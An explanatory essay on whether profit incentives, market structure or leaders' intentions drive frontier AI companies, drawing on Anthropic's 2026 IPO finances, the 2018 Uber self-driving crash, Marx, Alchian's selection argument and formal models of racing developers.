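# Profit incentives, market structure and good intentions in AI development

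## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The heads of several of them have publicly warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but they continue to build it quickly. One view, called the structural account, is that a company's incentives and constraints explain most of what it does, so replacing its chief executive with a more careful one would change little.

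Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. In September 2026 he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in an interview that no lab has solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems to human values (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*). In 2023 both men signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (ABC11, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Experts have no agreed estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction.

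Amodei's essay asked the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. By late October Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5.5, to keep up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Umoh (2026) describes the puzzle in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, writing that these leaders fear the race they are trying to win.

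### Bad people, mistaken beliefs or incentives

The bluntest explanation is that the people in charge are greedy, and that their warnings are a way to sell their products or shut out competitors. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that a slowdown would create a cartel because only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions that Amodei's essay could be read as a marketing ploy before the share sale, then takes the worry at face value. If greed is the explanation, a company's conduct should depend on the character of its leaders. A company whose founders sincerely fear the technology should hold back where others press on, and the warnings should stop once they cost the speaker money.

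Perhaps the leaders are sincere and wrong. They may underrate the danger, or overrate the good they do by being at the front. Amodei (2026) sets out beliefs of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so a careful company can lower it, above all by getting its rivals to follow. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in the practices. Amodei also argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The beliefs explanation therefore predicts that leaders change their conduct as the evidence changes, and that people who think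 the danger is greater act differently, for example by quitting.

The incentives explanation is that each company might prefer that everybody slow down but gains nothing by slowing down alone, so nobody has to be greedy or mistaken. If so, companies with different founders and purposes should come to behave alike. Their leaders should ask for a rule that limits every competitor at once rather than act alone. Conduct should also change when the rules or payoffs change, even with the same people in charge. Altman and Amodei both deny that money will ultimately decide what they do. Altman told the interviewer that, if safety required it, he would announce a decision "extremely against your financial interest" to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of Anthropic's listing not to bend to business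 or political pressure. If incentives determine conduct, a company will find such a promise hard to keep alone and much easier to keep when its rivals stop too.

The explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. Somebody in that position has an incentive to believe that building is right. People who come to believe otherwise tend to leave, so those who remain will be sincere. Their sincerity is evidence against greed, but not against the influence of incentives. Amodei himself acknowledges these pressures. His January 2026 essay called the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap", as Quartz noted, and his November essay concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that being ahead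 speeds up the whole field. Social theorists have long debated how much room such forces leave for individual choice, in what is known as the structure and agency debate.

### Who pays for a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts. To train a model, the developer feeds an enormous quantity of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions or trillions of internal numbers until the output improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and talent. That cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate,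 a training run that costs $100 million one year would cost $350 million the next and more than $1.2 billion the year after. The developer pays nearly all of this before the model has any customers, then has to start on the next model because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, shows how this affects a company's accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that computing power and infrastructure, for training and running models, cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue. The company lost $693 million on its operations over that period, though it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that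 was an accounting charge, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders can swap for shares, and when the shares became more valuable, accounting rules counted the increase as a loss.

So Anthropic can manage its current bills. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion, a figure that the blogger thezvi finds striking in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its future commitments are the strain. Since the end of 2025 it has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure, about twelve times its sales in the year to September 2026. The agreements run for between one and 20 years, and much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Developers must order this capacity years ahead, based on a guess about demand. Amodei has said that if revenue grew fivefold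 a year when the company had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

Some of the money comes from customers, including nearly 12,000 organisations that each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. They want the best model available at the price and can switch when a rival has a better one. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 140% in the spring to about 45% in the summer, and thezvi attributes part of the drop to models that users liked less than OpenAI's.

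Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also fund AI development and get much of the money back. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both will invest billions more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. They and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude to their own customers for a fee, which brings in 48% of Anthropic's revenue. All three offer models that compete with Claude. Chip companies help with financing too. In one deal, a company set up solely to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic borrowed $35 billion to do so, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs most of the debt. The lenders expect repayment on schedule.

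Shareholders expect growth. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, some 43 times its revenue over the year to September, which makes sense only if sales keep multiplying. Many investors sold shares after the calls for a slowdown in September, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. They cannot simply vote the founders out, because a single share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can elect most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Investors influence the company through its need for more capital and through its employees, thousands of whom became millionaires on the day of the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

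Other developers face milder versions of this. Google can fund DeepMind from its other businesses. OpenAI depends on outside investors, but Altman said in September that this was an "ill-advised moment to go public" given the safety problems and that the company felt no pressure to do so, according to The Tribune's *Can't let egos get in the way*.

### Why a market can undersupply safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a driver who takes a car into a crowded city centre slows other people down and pays nothing for it. Bengio and colleagues make the standard argument that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. If somebody uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of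 a person, the price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victim. Bengio and colleagues word the claim cautiously (companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised"), and they do not estimate the size of the shortfall in this passage.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an extra month of testing would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The month would prevent $1 billion in expected damage, five times its cost. But suppose the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, because most victims could never prove whose model hurt them. Its own expected saving would then be $100 million, half the cost of the month, and a manager who considers only profit would skip the testing. Courts could correct this incentive by making the developer pay for all the damage, but Bengio and colleagues say it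 is uncertain whether existing liability law can do that for AI.

No court could make an AI company pay for all the damage from the largest accidents. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident might do too much damage for the company to insure against, according to International Business Times. Amodei put the damage from an internet takeover at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than all the cash and short-term investments the company held in June.

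Extinction is different because it would also kill the shareholders. An externality alone cannot explain why anyone would risk that, unless they also believed a rival would take the risk anyway.

That thought reflects a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and everyone ends up with the same view as before but less comfortable. In the invented example, most of the $200 million in lost sales would go to competitors that did not wait. If every developer tested for the extra month, customers would have nowhere else to go, and the delay would cost each developer little. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off among real companies, where a delay for testing can hand market share to a less cautious competitor,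 and among countries that see AI as a strategic asset. This is a collective-action problem only if all the parties prefer that everybody slow down. If one of them thinks that speed is good for the world, they disagree about the goal, and coordination will not resolve that.

Another difficulty is that published safety research is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A company that develops a better way to test models and publishes it pays for all the work, while its rivals get the method free. Economists therefore expect companies to do too little of this research. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on the same copying to spread published safety techniques to other companies. Copying can spread a technique and still discourage companies from developing new ones, because it takes away the inventor's commercial edge.

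The strength of these pressures on a company depends on market structure, meaning how many firms compete, how similar they are, and how much the first or largest one gains. The only bakery in a village can close for a week to mend its oven with less risk of losing customers than one of five on the same street. In a winner-take-all market, a small lead brings nearly the whole reward, as when two runners finish a hundredth of a second apart and only the winner gets sponsors. Competition becomes a race, in the sense used here, when the reward for being first is so large that firms give up safety for speed.

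Current sales do not look winner-take-all, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have large businesses and the lead has changed hands. But the market would become winner-take-all if the first company to use AI to build better AI gained a permanent lead. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build better AI this way, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies that expect the first to succeed to keep its lead have reason to race now, whether or not they are right.

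A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. For example, a bakery's purpose might be to hire former prisoners, and its directors could keep doing so in a bad year without failing in their duty to the owners. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The form is meant to limit the influence of profit by letting directors forgo some of it, but it doesn't affect the $417 billion.

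### What could tell the explanations apart

A company might loosen one of its own safety rules out of greed, because of an honest change of mind, or under pressure from a rival. Most single facts about the industry also have several possible explanations, and the available kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

Formal models show what follows if companies face certain payoffs, but not whether companies actually face them. Experiments measure how real people behave under competition, though usually for small sums and rarely with chief executives. Histories of other industries offer decades of data on decisions involving real money, but findings about cars or medicines may not apply to AI models. Histories of AI companies cover the relevant firms, but there are very few of them, and nobody can test what would have happened with different founders. Written safety policies are dated, so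 readers can see exactly when a promise changed, though they must often guess why. Released products show what a company was willing to sell. Insiders know at least some of the reasons for a company's decisions, but they also have their own choice to leave or stay to justify.

The 2026 attempts to slow down together come closest to a direct test of the incentives explanation, which predicts that companies will jointly agree to a slowdown that each would refuse alone. These attempts are only a few months old, and governments with their own aims also affect the result.

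## The structural argument and its critics

People who study the dangers of AI have tended to sort them into misuse, such as a fraudster cloning somebody's voice to empty a bank account, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, which is either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Remedies then address only that step. Courts punish the fraudster, and managers tell the engineers to be more careful without asking why they were rushing.

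Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask about the situation as well. They suggest imagining that one person or company had behaved differently. Sometimes the danger would have dropped sharply, but in many cases, they argue, it would have stayed about the same because others face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche. A single skier may set it off, but it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep.

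In the structural argument, a technology and the situation people are in can each change the other. By one account of the First World War, which historians still dispute, European railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped spread the war even though the trains ran exactly as intended. The direction that matters for AI companies is the other one, in which a situation changes how people build a technology.

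### The crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a death in Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Fortune (2018), the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The software classed her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that emergency braking was needed, but Uber disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to step in, was looking elsewhere.

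Commentators at first blamed brittle vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point instead to the engineers' decision to switch off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view, better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

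Uber gave reporters a different reason, saying that Volvo had designed its automatic brake for a human driver and that the brake was incompatible with Uber's own system, according to Streetsblog (2019). That explains only part of the decision, because Uber had also ruled out immediate emergency braking by its own software. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, and the car avoided it in 17, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the agency also criticised Uber's safety culture and the lack of federal standards. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to the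 same article.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test gives one result for Herzberg's death and another for the overall risk of a crash. Had the safety driver been watching, Herzberg would probably have lived, so her death depended on one person. But if a company sends out cars without emergency brakes and relies on one bored person in each, one of the cars will probably hit somebody eventually, and a more attentive driver in one car changes that very little. In *Social Explanation and Social Structure* (2012), the philosopher Sally Haslanger illustrates the difference with a Galton board, an upright board on which balls fall through rows of pins. Where one ball lands is a matter of chance, but the shape of the heap that many balls make depends on the pins.

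It is less clear how much competition contributed to the decision to switch off the brakes. One company made that decision, and a different manager might have refused. If competition explains it, other companies testing self-driving cars at the time should have taken similar risks, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not make that comparison. The case is good evidence that incentives inside a company can override caution, but the evidence about competition between companies is thin because it rests on what the engineers reportedly feared.

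### Constraint: a firm that holds back loses

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not spell out how pressure overrides a manager's good intentions. It could work by constraint, where a company that holds back loses to rivals that do not; by selection, where companies that hold back run out of money and only the others are left; or by adaptation, where the people inside a company come to believe in whatever their jobs require. These mechanisms can operate together, but each needs its own evidence.

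The argument from constraint has four premises:

1. Extra care costs a company time, money or performance.
2. Its customers, investors or staff can move to a rival that takes less care.
3. It cannot make its rivals take the same care.
4. The loss would be bigger than its leaders are willing or able to bear.

If all four conditions hold, the company will not take the extra care alone, even if its leaders want to. The leaders may well ask for a rule that binds everyone. Game theorists have built formal models of this reasoning, in which developers race for one prize.

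Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), made the same argument about working hours in Victorian factories. Overwork, he wrote, did not "depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because competition imposed "external coercive laws" on all of them. His best evidence, given in a footnote, is an 1863 petition in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government to limit working hours by law. The firms deplored the overwork of children but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent it. Marx took the petition from an official inquiry's report, so it doesn't depend on his word. The firms' request is very close to what the heads of AI companies asked for in 2026.

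But the same chapter shows mill owners fighting a common rule. An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day from the following May. Many mill owners responded by moving workers in and out in short relays across a 15-hour day, so that no inspector could tell who had worked how long. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in one case. An inspector had refused the relay scheme of a cotton spinner named Eskrigge, who then sat as a magistrate and acquitted another spinner running an identical one. Some owners eventually complained that one law held in Yorkshire and another in Lancashire, and in 1850 Parliament imposed fixed hours.

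Competition can stop a company from acting alone without making it want a common rule. The potters expected a law to relieve them, while many cotton masters expected one to cost them money. A company that lobbies against a common rule can't also claim to be trapped by the lack of one.

A voluntary agreement may help some firms more than others. When cotton became expensive, the manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to shorten hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support the campaign. Critics of an AI slowdown similarly fear that it would strengthen the companies that are already strongest.

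The last of the four premises is the weakest for AI, because leaders in a market with few companies do have choices. A wheat farmer has to sell at the market price or not at all. Large companies in a market with few competitors also face constraints, but they can influence prices and outmanoeuvre one another. Economists have known since the work of Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson in 1933 that theory cannot predict with certainty what such companies will do. Kenneth Waltz took this kind of market as his model in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which explained the behaviour of states partly by analogy with firms.

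In a 1994 article, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn set out when structural explanations should succeed. On their account, as summarised in Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), an observer can sometimes infer people's interests from their position alone. A peasant on the edge of starvation, for example, avoids risk whatever his temperament. Such explanations work best when scarcity leaves people very little choice. Anthropic had more choice than that in 2026. It had enough cash for a month's delay, but it might not have survived a delay of several years because of its commitments to computing and infrastructure. The strength of the constraint therefore depends on how long a company would have to hold back.

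### Selection: the firms that are left

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a market can produce profitable behaviour even if nobody in it is trying to make a profit. His argument resembles natural selection:

1. Companies behave differently, by design or by luck.
2. Only companies whose income exceeds their costs can keep going.
3. The others shrink or close.

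Eventually, most surviving companies will be ones that behave profitably, whatever their founders intended. Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise. If somebody moved the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic would change although no traveller had changed course.

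If this is how AI companies come to behave alike, replacing one company's chief executive with a more careful one would leave that company without the profits it needs to survive. The way to change companies' behaviour is to change which behaviour is profitable, for example with a law that makes careless companies pay for the damage they do.

In Alchian's version of the argument, a company needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones, and it has to beat only its actual competitors. This is a milder claim than the popular idea that only the greediest survive. He compares it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. If every frontier developer spent a fifth of its computing power on safety research, the spending would put none of them at a competitive disadvantage. Selection works against care only when a less careful rival is ready to take the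 business.

Luck also makes it hard to tell why a company survived. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead and the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by luck alone. With only a handful of frontier developers, most of them young, a shared habit among the survivors could be a coincidence. The economist Sidney Winter also objected that companies cannot learn profitable behaviour from others if it is accidental, and that weak competition makes for weak selection.

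### Selection applied to AI

In 2024 some writers on AI safety used selection to argue that no frontier developer can put its mission before profit for long. A developer that wants to make AI safer, they reason, needs the most capable models, partly to understand them and partly because good researchers want to work on them. Only big technology companies and very large investors can pay for such models, and these backers can also fund a different developer or build models themselves. Suppose Microsoft spends billions on a model and the developer withholds it out of concern for the public, when liability law doesn't require it to. Microsoft's managers would look imprudent at best, and at worst they would have failed in their duty to shareholders. Backers will therefore prefer a developer that appears intent on profit, and a developer that loses its backers can't afford the next model.

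If this argument is right, an unusual corporate structure, such as a charity's board in charge of a company, should last only as long as it costs investors little. Managers can always say that profit serves the mission because it pays for researchers and chips. If the board still resists, the cloud company can send its computing power elsewhere and the researchers will follow. Safety frameworks, the developers' own published rules on testing and safeguards, should last only until they become inconvenient, since the company can rewrite them and no outsider can enforce them. Turning these frameworks into law would not help much, because legislators would start from the limits the companies had proposed for themselves.

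If the structural argument is right, developers will support regulation in principle but oppose or reshape particular bills. Their policy staff don't have to be dishonest for this to happen. Managers can veto proposals or cut a team's budget, and staff who own shares learn which ideas to avoid. If competition constrains a careful company, that company should welcome a strict rule that binds everyone. A company's record on specific bills is therefore better evidence than its general statements about regulation.

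The histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of their safety frameworks, can show how far these predictions came true, but the argument itself has weaknesses. Alchian's companies survive on profits they have already made. AI developers have survived for years on investors' money, so their survival depends on beliefs about future profits, which can vary widely. Investors accepted a cap on their returns at OpenAI and a public benefit corporation at Anthropic, neither of which suggests a company intent on maximum profit. A defender can reply that those terms had not yet cost investors much. That reply is fair only if the defender says in advance how high a cost would make investors revolt. Otherwise no outcome could count against the theory, because any structure that lasts could be called untested and any that falls would be taken as confirmation.

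A developer that drops a safety commitment can also look untrustworthy to customers and staff, and it may face lawsuits from investors who relied on the promise. Researchers who worry about safety, who are among the people a developer most needs, can leave. A large company with a secure position can afford to act on its managers' principles. Apple, for example, has promised a carbon-neutral supply chain by 2030 and is unlikely to lose its place in consumer electronics as a result. In a race, the pressure may even reverse, since a serious accident shortly before the finish could drive away the leader's investors and bring in regulators. Proponents of the selection argument accept that profit often favours safety, because customers want reliable products.

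### Adaptation: coming to believe in the job

Waltz named two ways a system shapes its members. Competition rewards those who behave as the situation demands, and the rest copy them. Socialisation works through praise, ridicule and habit, until the members of a group behave alike without being told to. Satz and Ferejohn similarly suggest that the environment of firms and political parties tends to favour people whose psychology already fits it.

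Inside an AI company, adaptation would work gradually. The company hires people who think that building the technology is right. Their colleagues agree with them, and their shares gain value as the company grows. Once the doubters have left, the company does just what competition would have required anyway, and nobody in it feels forced. Karpf's remark about Amodei's incentive to believe is an argument of this kind. (Alchian also writes of "adapting", but he means that managers imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error.)

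Adaptation is hard to test because a sincere denial fits it as well as a confession does. Better evidence would come from following the same people over time, to see whether their estimates of the danger fall after they join a company or rise after they sell their shares. Even a clear result would not settle whether the people inside the companies are wrong. Critics of AI companies also have jobs, readers and donors that reward their beliefs, and that does not prove the critics are mistaken.

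### Races without a market

Some critics reject the whole structural argument because competitive races can happen without capitalism. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, yet it quickly built nuclear and biological weapons, and its accidents included the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Chernobyl. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and provides some of its money.

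This objection defeats the claim that profit is the only cause, but it does less damage to the broader structural account, in which rivalry between states can produce the same behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would build them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. This is the argument from constraint applied to armies instead of companies, and the problem is harder to solve because no government stands above the rivals to impose a common rule. However, competition alone cannot explain Chernobyl, because the power station had no competitors.

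Profit may still make AI development faster. An investor who pays for a data centre expects to own part of the returns, while an official who orders one gains little personally. Governments also have to think about unrest and unemployment, which a company can leave to others. So a state-run race might be slower, but abolishing profit would not end it.

### Mixed causes and excuses

Most disasters have more than one kind of cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk instead of as a separate category. Engineers at Uber made an error of judgement, but they also had bad incentives. A propagandist who uses a leaked AI model has bad intentions, but depends on researchers who published it for the sake of their reputations. So it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is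 structural. It still makes sense to ask whether new incentives would reduce a particular risk more than new managers would, because that question has an answer even when the causes are mixed.

A more serious worry is that calling a risk "structural" excuses the people responsible. Krueger, an AI researcher, had complained that the word "accident" absolves developers who should have known better. In the discussion below *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that "structural" is worse, because it sounds as if nobody in particular was in the wrong. Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but his own concern was that people who hear "accident" will think developers need only be more careful, and will overlook the incentives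 that push them to be careless.

A structural explanation does not require that anybody lacked a choice. The philosopher Amie Thomasson (2016) discusses why many more women than men leave their jobs to look after young children. Explaining this by free choice alone leaves nothing more to say and no policy to change, while the answer "society" is vague and disrespectful to the women who made the decision. Thomasson sees a way between the two in Haslanger's work. Unlike a dog treat inside a thrown ball, which goes wherever the ball goes, people act for reasons within the limits that their position sets. Ross (2021), in *What is social structural explanation?*, likewise treats social structure as a constraint, one kind of cause among several. These limits can explain why so many people in the same position make similar choices, even though each person still chooses.

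Marx went further towards excusing people. In the preface to *Capital* he treats capitalists as "personifications of economic categories" and says that his standpoint, less than any other, can make the individual responsible for relations that produced him. This is a reasonable method for studying an economy, but it excuses too much as a moral rule. If ten people push a car off a cliff when six would have been enough, each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without them. If that were an excuse, none of them would be responsible. "If we don't build it, somebody else will" has the same flaw. At most it shows that stopping alone would achieve little, which is a reason to look for a way to stop together.

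How much blame remains depends partly on what a person knew. The discussion of the *Clarifications* post includes a legal scale that runs from intent, through known side effects, to recklessness (knowing that harm might follow), negligence (failing to know what one should have known) and pure accident. One commenter found it hard to believe that Uber's engineers did not realise that switching off the brake would make the car less safe. The case of AI company heads is clearer, because they have publicly warned of catastrophe and could not call it unforeseeable afterwards. They would have to argue that the risk was justified because less careful rivals would have taken a bigger one. That defence depends on facts about the rivals and on whether the company tried to get them to stop.

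Responsibility also depends on how much power the person had over the situation. An engineer at Uber who feared for the unit's future could have objected or resigned, at some personal sacrifice, but could not have changed the pressure on everyone else. The chief executive could have changed it by promising that nobody would lose their job because a car braked too often.

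## Models of developers racing for one prize

The argument from constraint compares what a company gains by taking care with what it loses to a rival that does not. Formal models assign numbers to both and can show when a well-meaning company would take less care because of competition. Most of the numbers are guesses, so the assumptions behind each model matter as much as its results.

### A game between two firms

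Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth 100 that only one can win. Each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. A catastrophe leaves both firms with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both firms are careful, 15% if one is fast and 30% if both are. These figures are invented.

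A firm's expected payoff is the chance that no catastrophe happens, times the firm's chance of winning, times 100. If both firms are careful, each can expect 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 = 49. If only one is careful, the fast firm can expect 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 = 68 and the careful firm 17. If both are fast, each can expect 35.

If the rival is careful, a firm gets 68 by being fast and 49 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it gets 35 by being fast and 17 by being careful. Speed is better either way, so game theorists say that speed "dominates". Both firms therefore go fast and get 35 each, although they would get 49 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess, they get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

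The result changes if speed is more dangerous:

| Risk with one fast firm / two fast firms | Both careful | Lone fast firm | Its careful rival | Both fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 30% | 49 each | 68 | 17 | 35 each | Speed dominates |
| 40% / 75% | 49 each | 48 | 12 | 12.5 each | Both careful or both fast |
| 50% / 90% | 49 each | 40 | 10 | 5 each | Care dominates |

With risks of 40% and 75%, a firm whose rival is careful gets 49 by being careful and 48 by speeding up, while a firm whose rival is fast gets 12.5 by being fast and 12 by slowing down. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both firms are careful and one where both are fast. In a Nash equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Which equilibrium the firms reach depends on what each expects of its rival. With risks of 50% and 90%, each firm does better by being careful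 whatever its rival does, so no rule is needed to make them careful.

If one firm is always careful, whatever the effect on its own payoff, the other still goes fast when the risk is 15% with one fast firm and 30% with two. The total risk then falls from 30% to 15%, but a rule that bound both firms would lower it to 2%. The careful firm's expected payoff drops from 35 to 17, while its rival's rises from 35 to 68. If the firms had to pay for their next model from their winnings, the careful firm would probably not last many rounds.

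With risks of 40% and 75%, the same saint would cut the risk from 75% to 2%, because a firm that is sure its rival will be careful prefers to be careful too. With risks of 50% and 90%, the saint would change nothing, because both firms were already careful. The structural claim that replacing one actor changes little is therefore true only of some races, and in others a single replacement can remove nearly all of the risk.

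### Skill, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) was the first formal model of this kind of race for AI. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

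A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that earns nothing when its rival wins has an enmity of 1, even if the two sets of engineers are friendly. Both firms in the game above have an enmity of 1 for this reason.

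Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, which is the difference between its own success and a rival's. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

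*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the chance of a disaster falls to zero. Cutting safety does not improve any team's chance of winning, because all teams cut by the same amount and each still wins one time in *n*.

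When μ is large, the teams' capabilities are so far apart that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, so they skimp less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest little that policymakers could do to raise μ beyond steering research towards approaches that reward skill more than risk-taking.

They also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
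|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead, so it takes big risks when the runner-up is close behind. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether skimping on safety would make a difference, so they skimp less.

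Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, and a weak winner is unlikely in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ equal to 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and about 0.5% with five.

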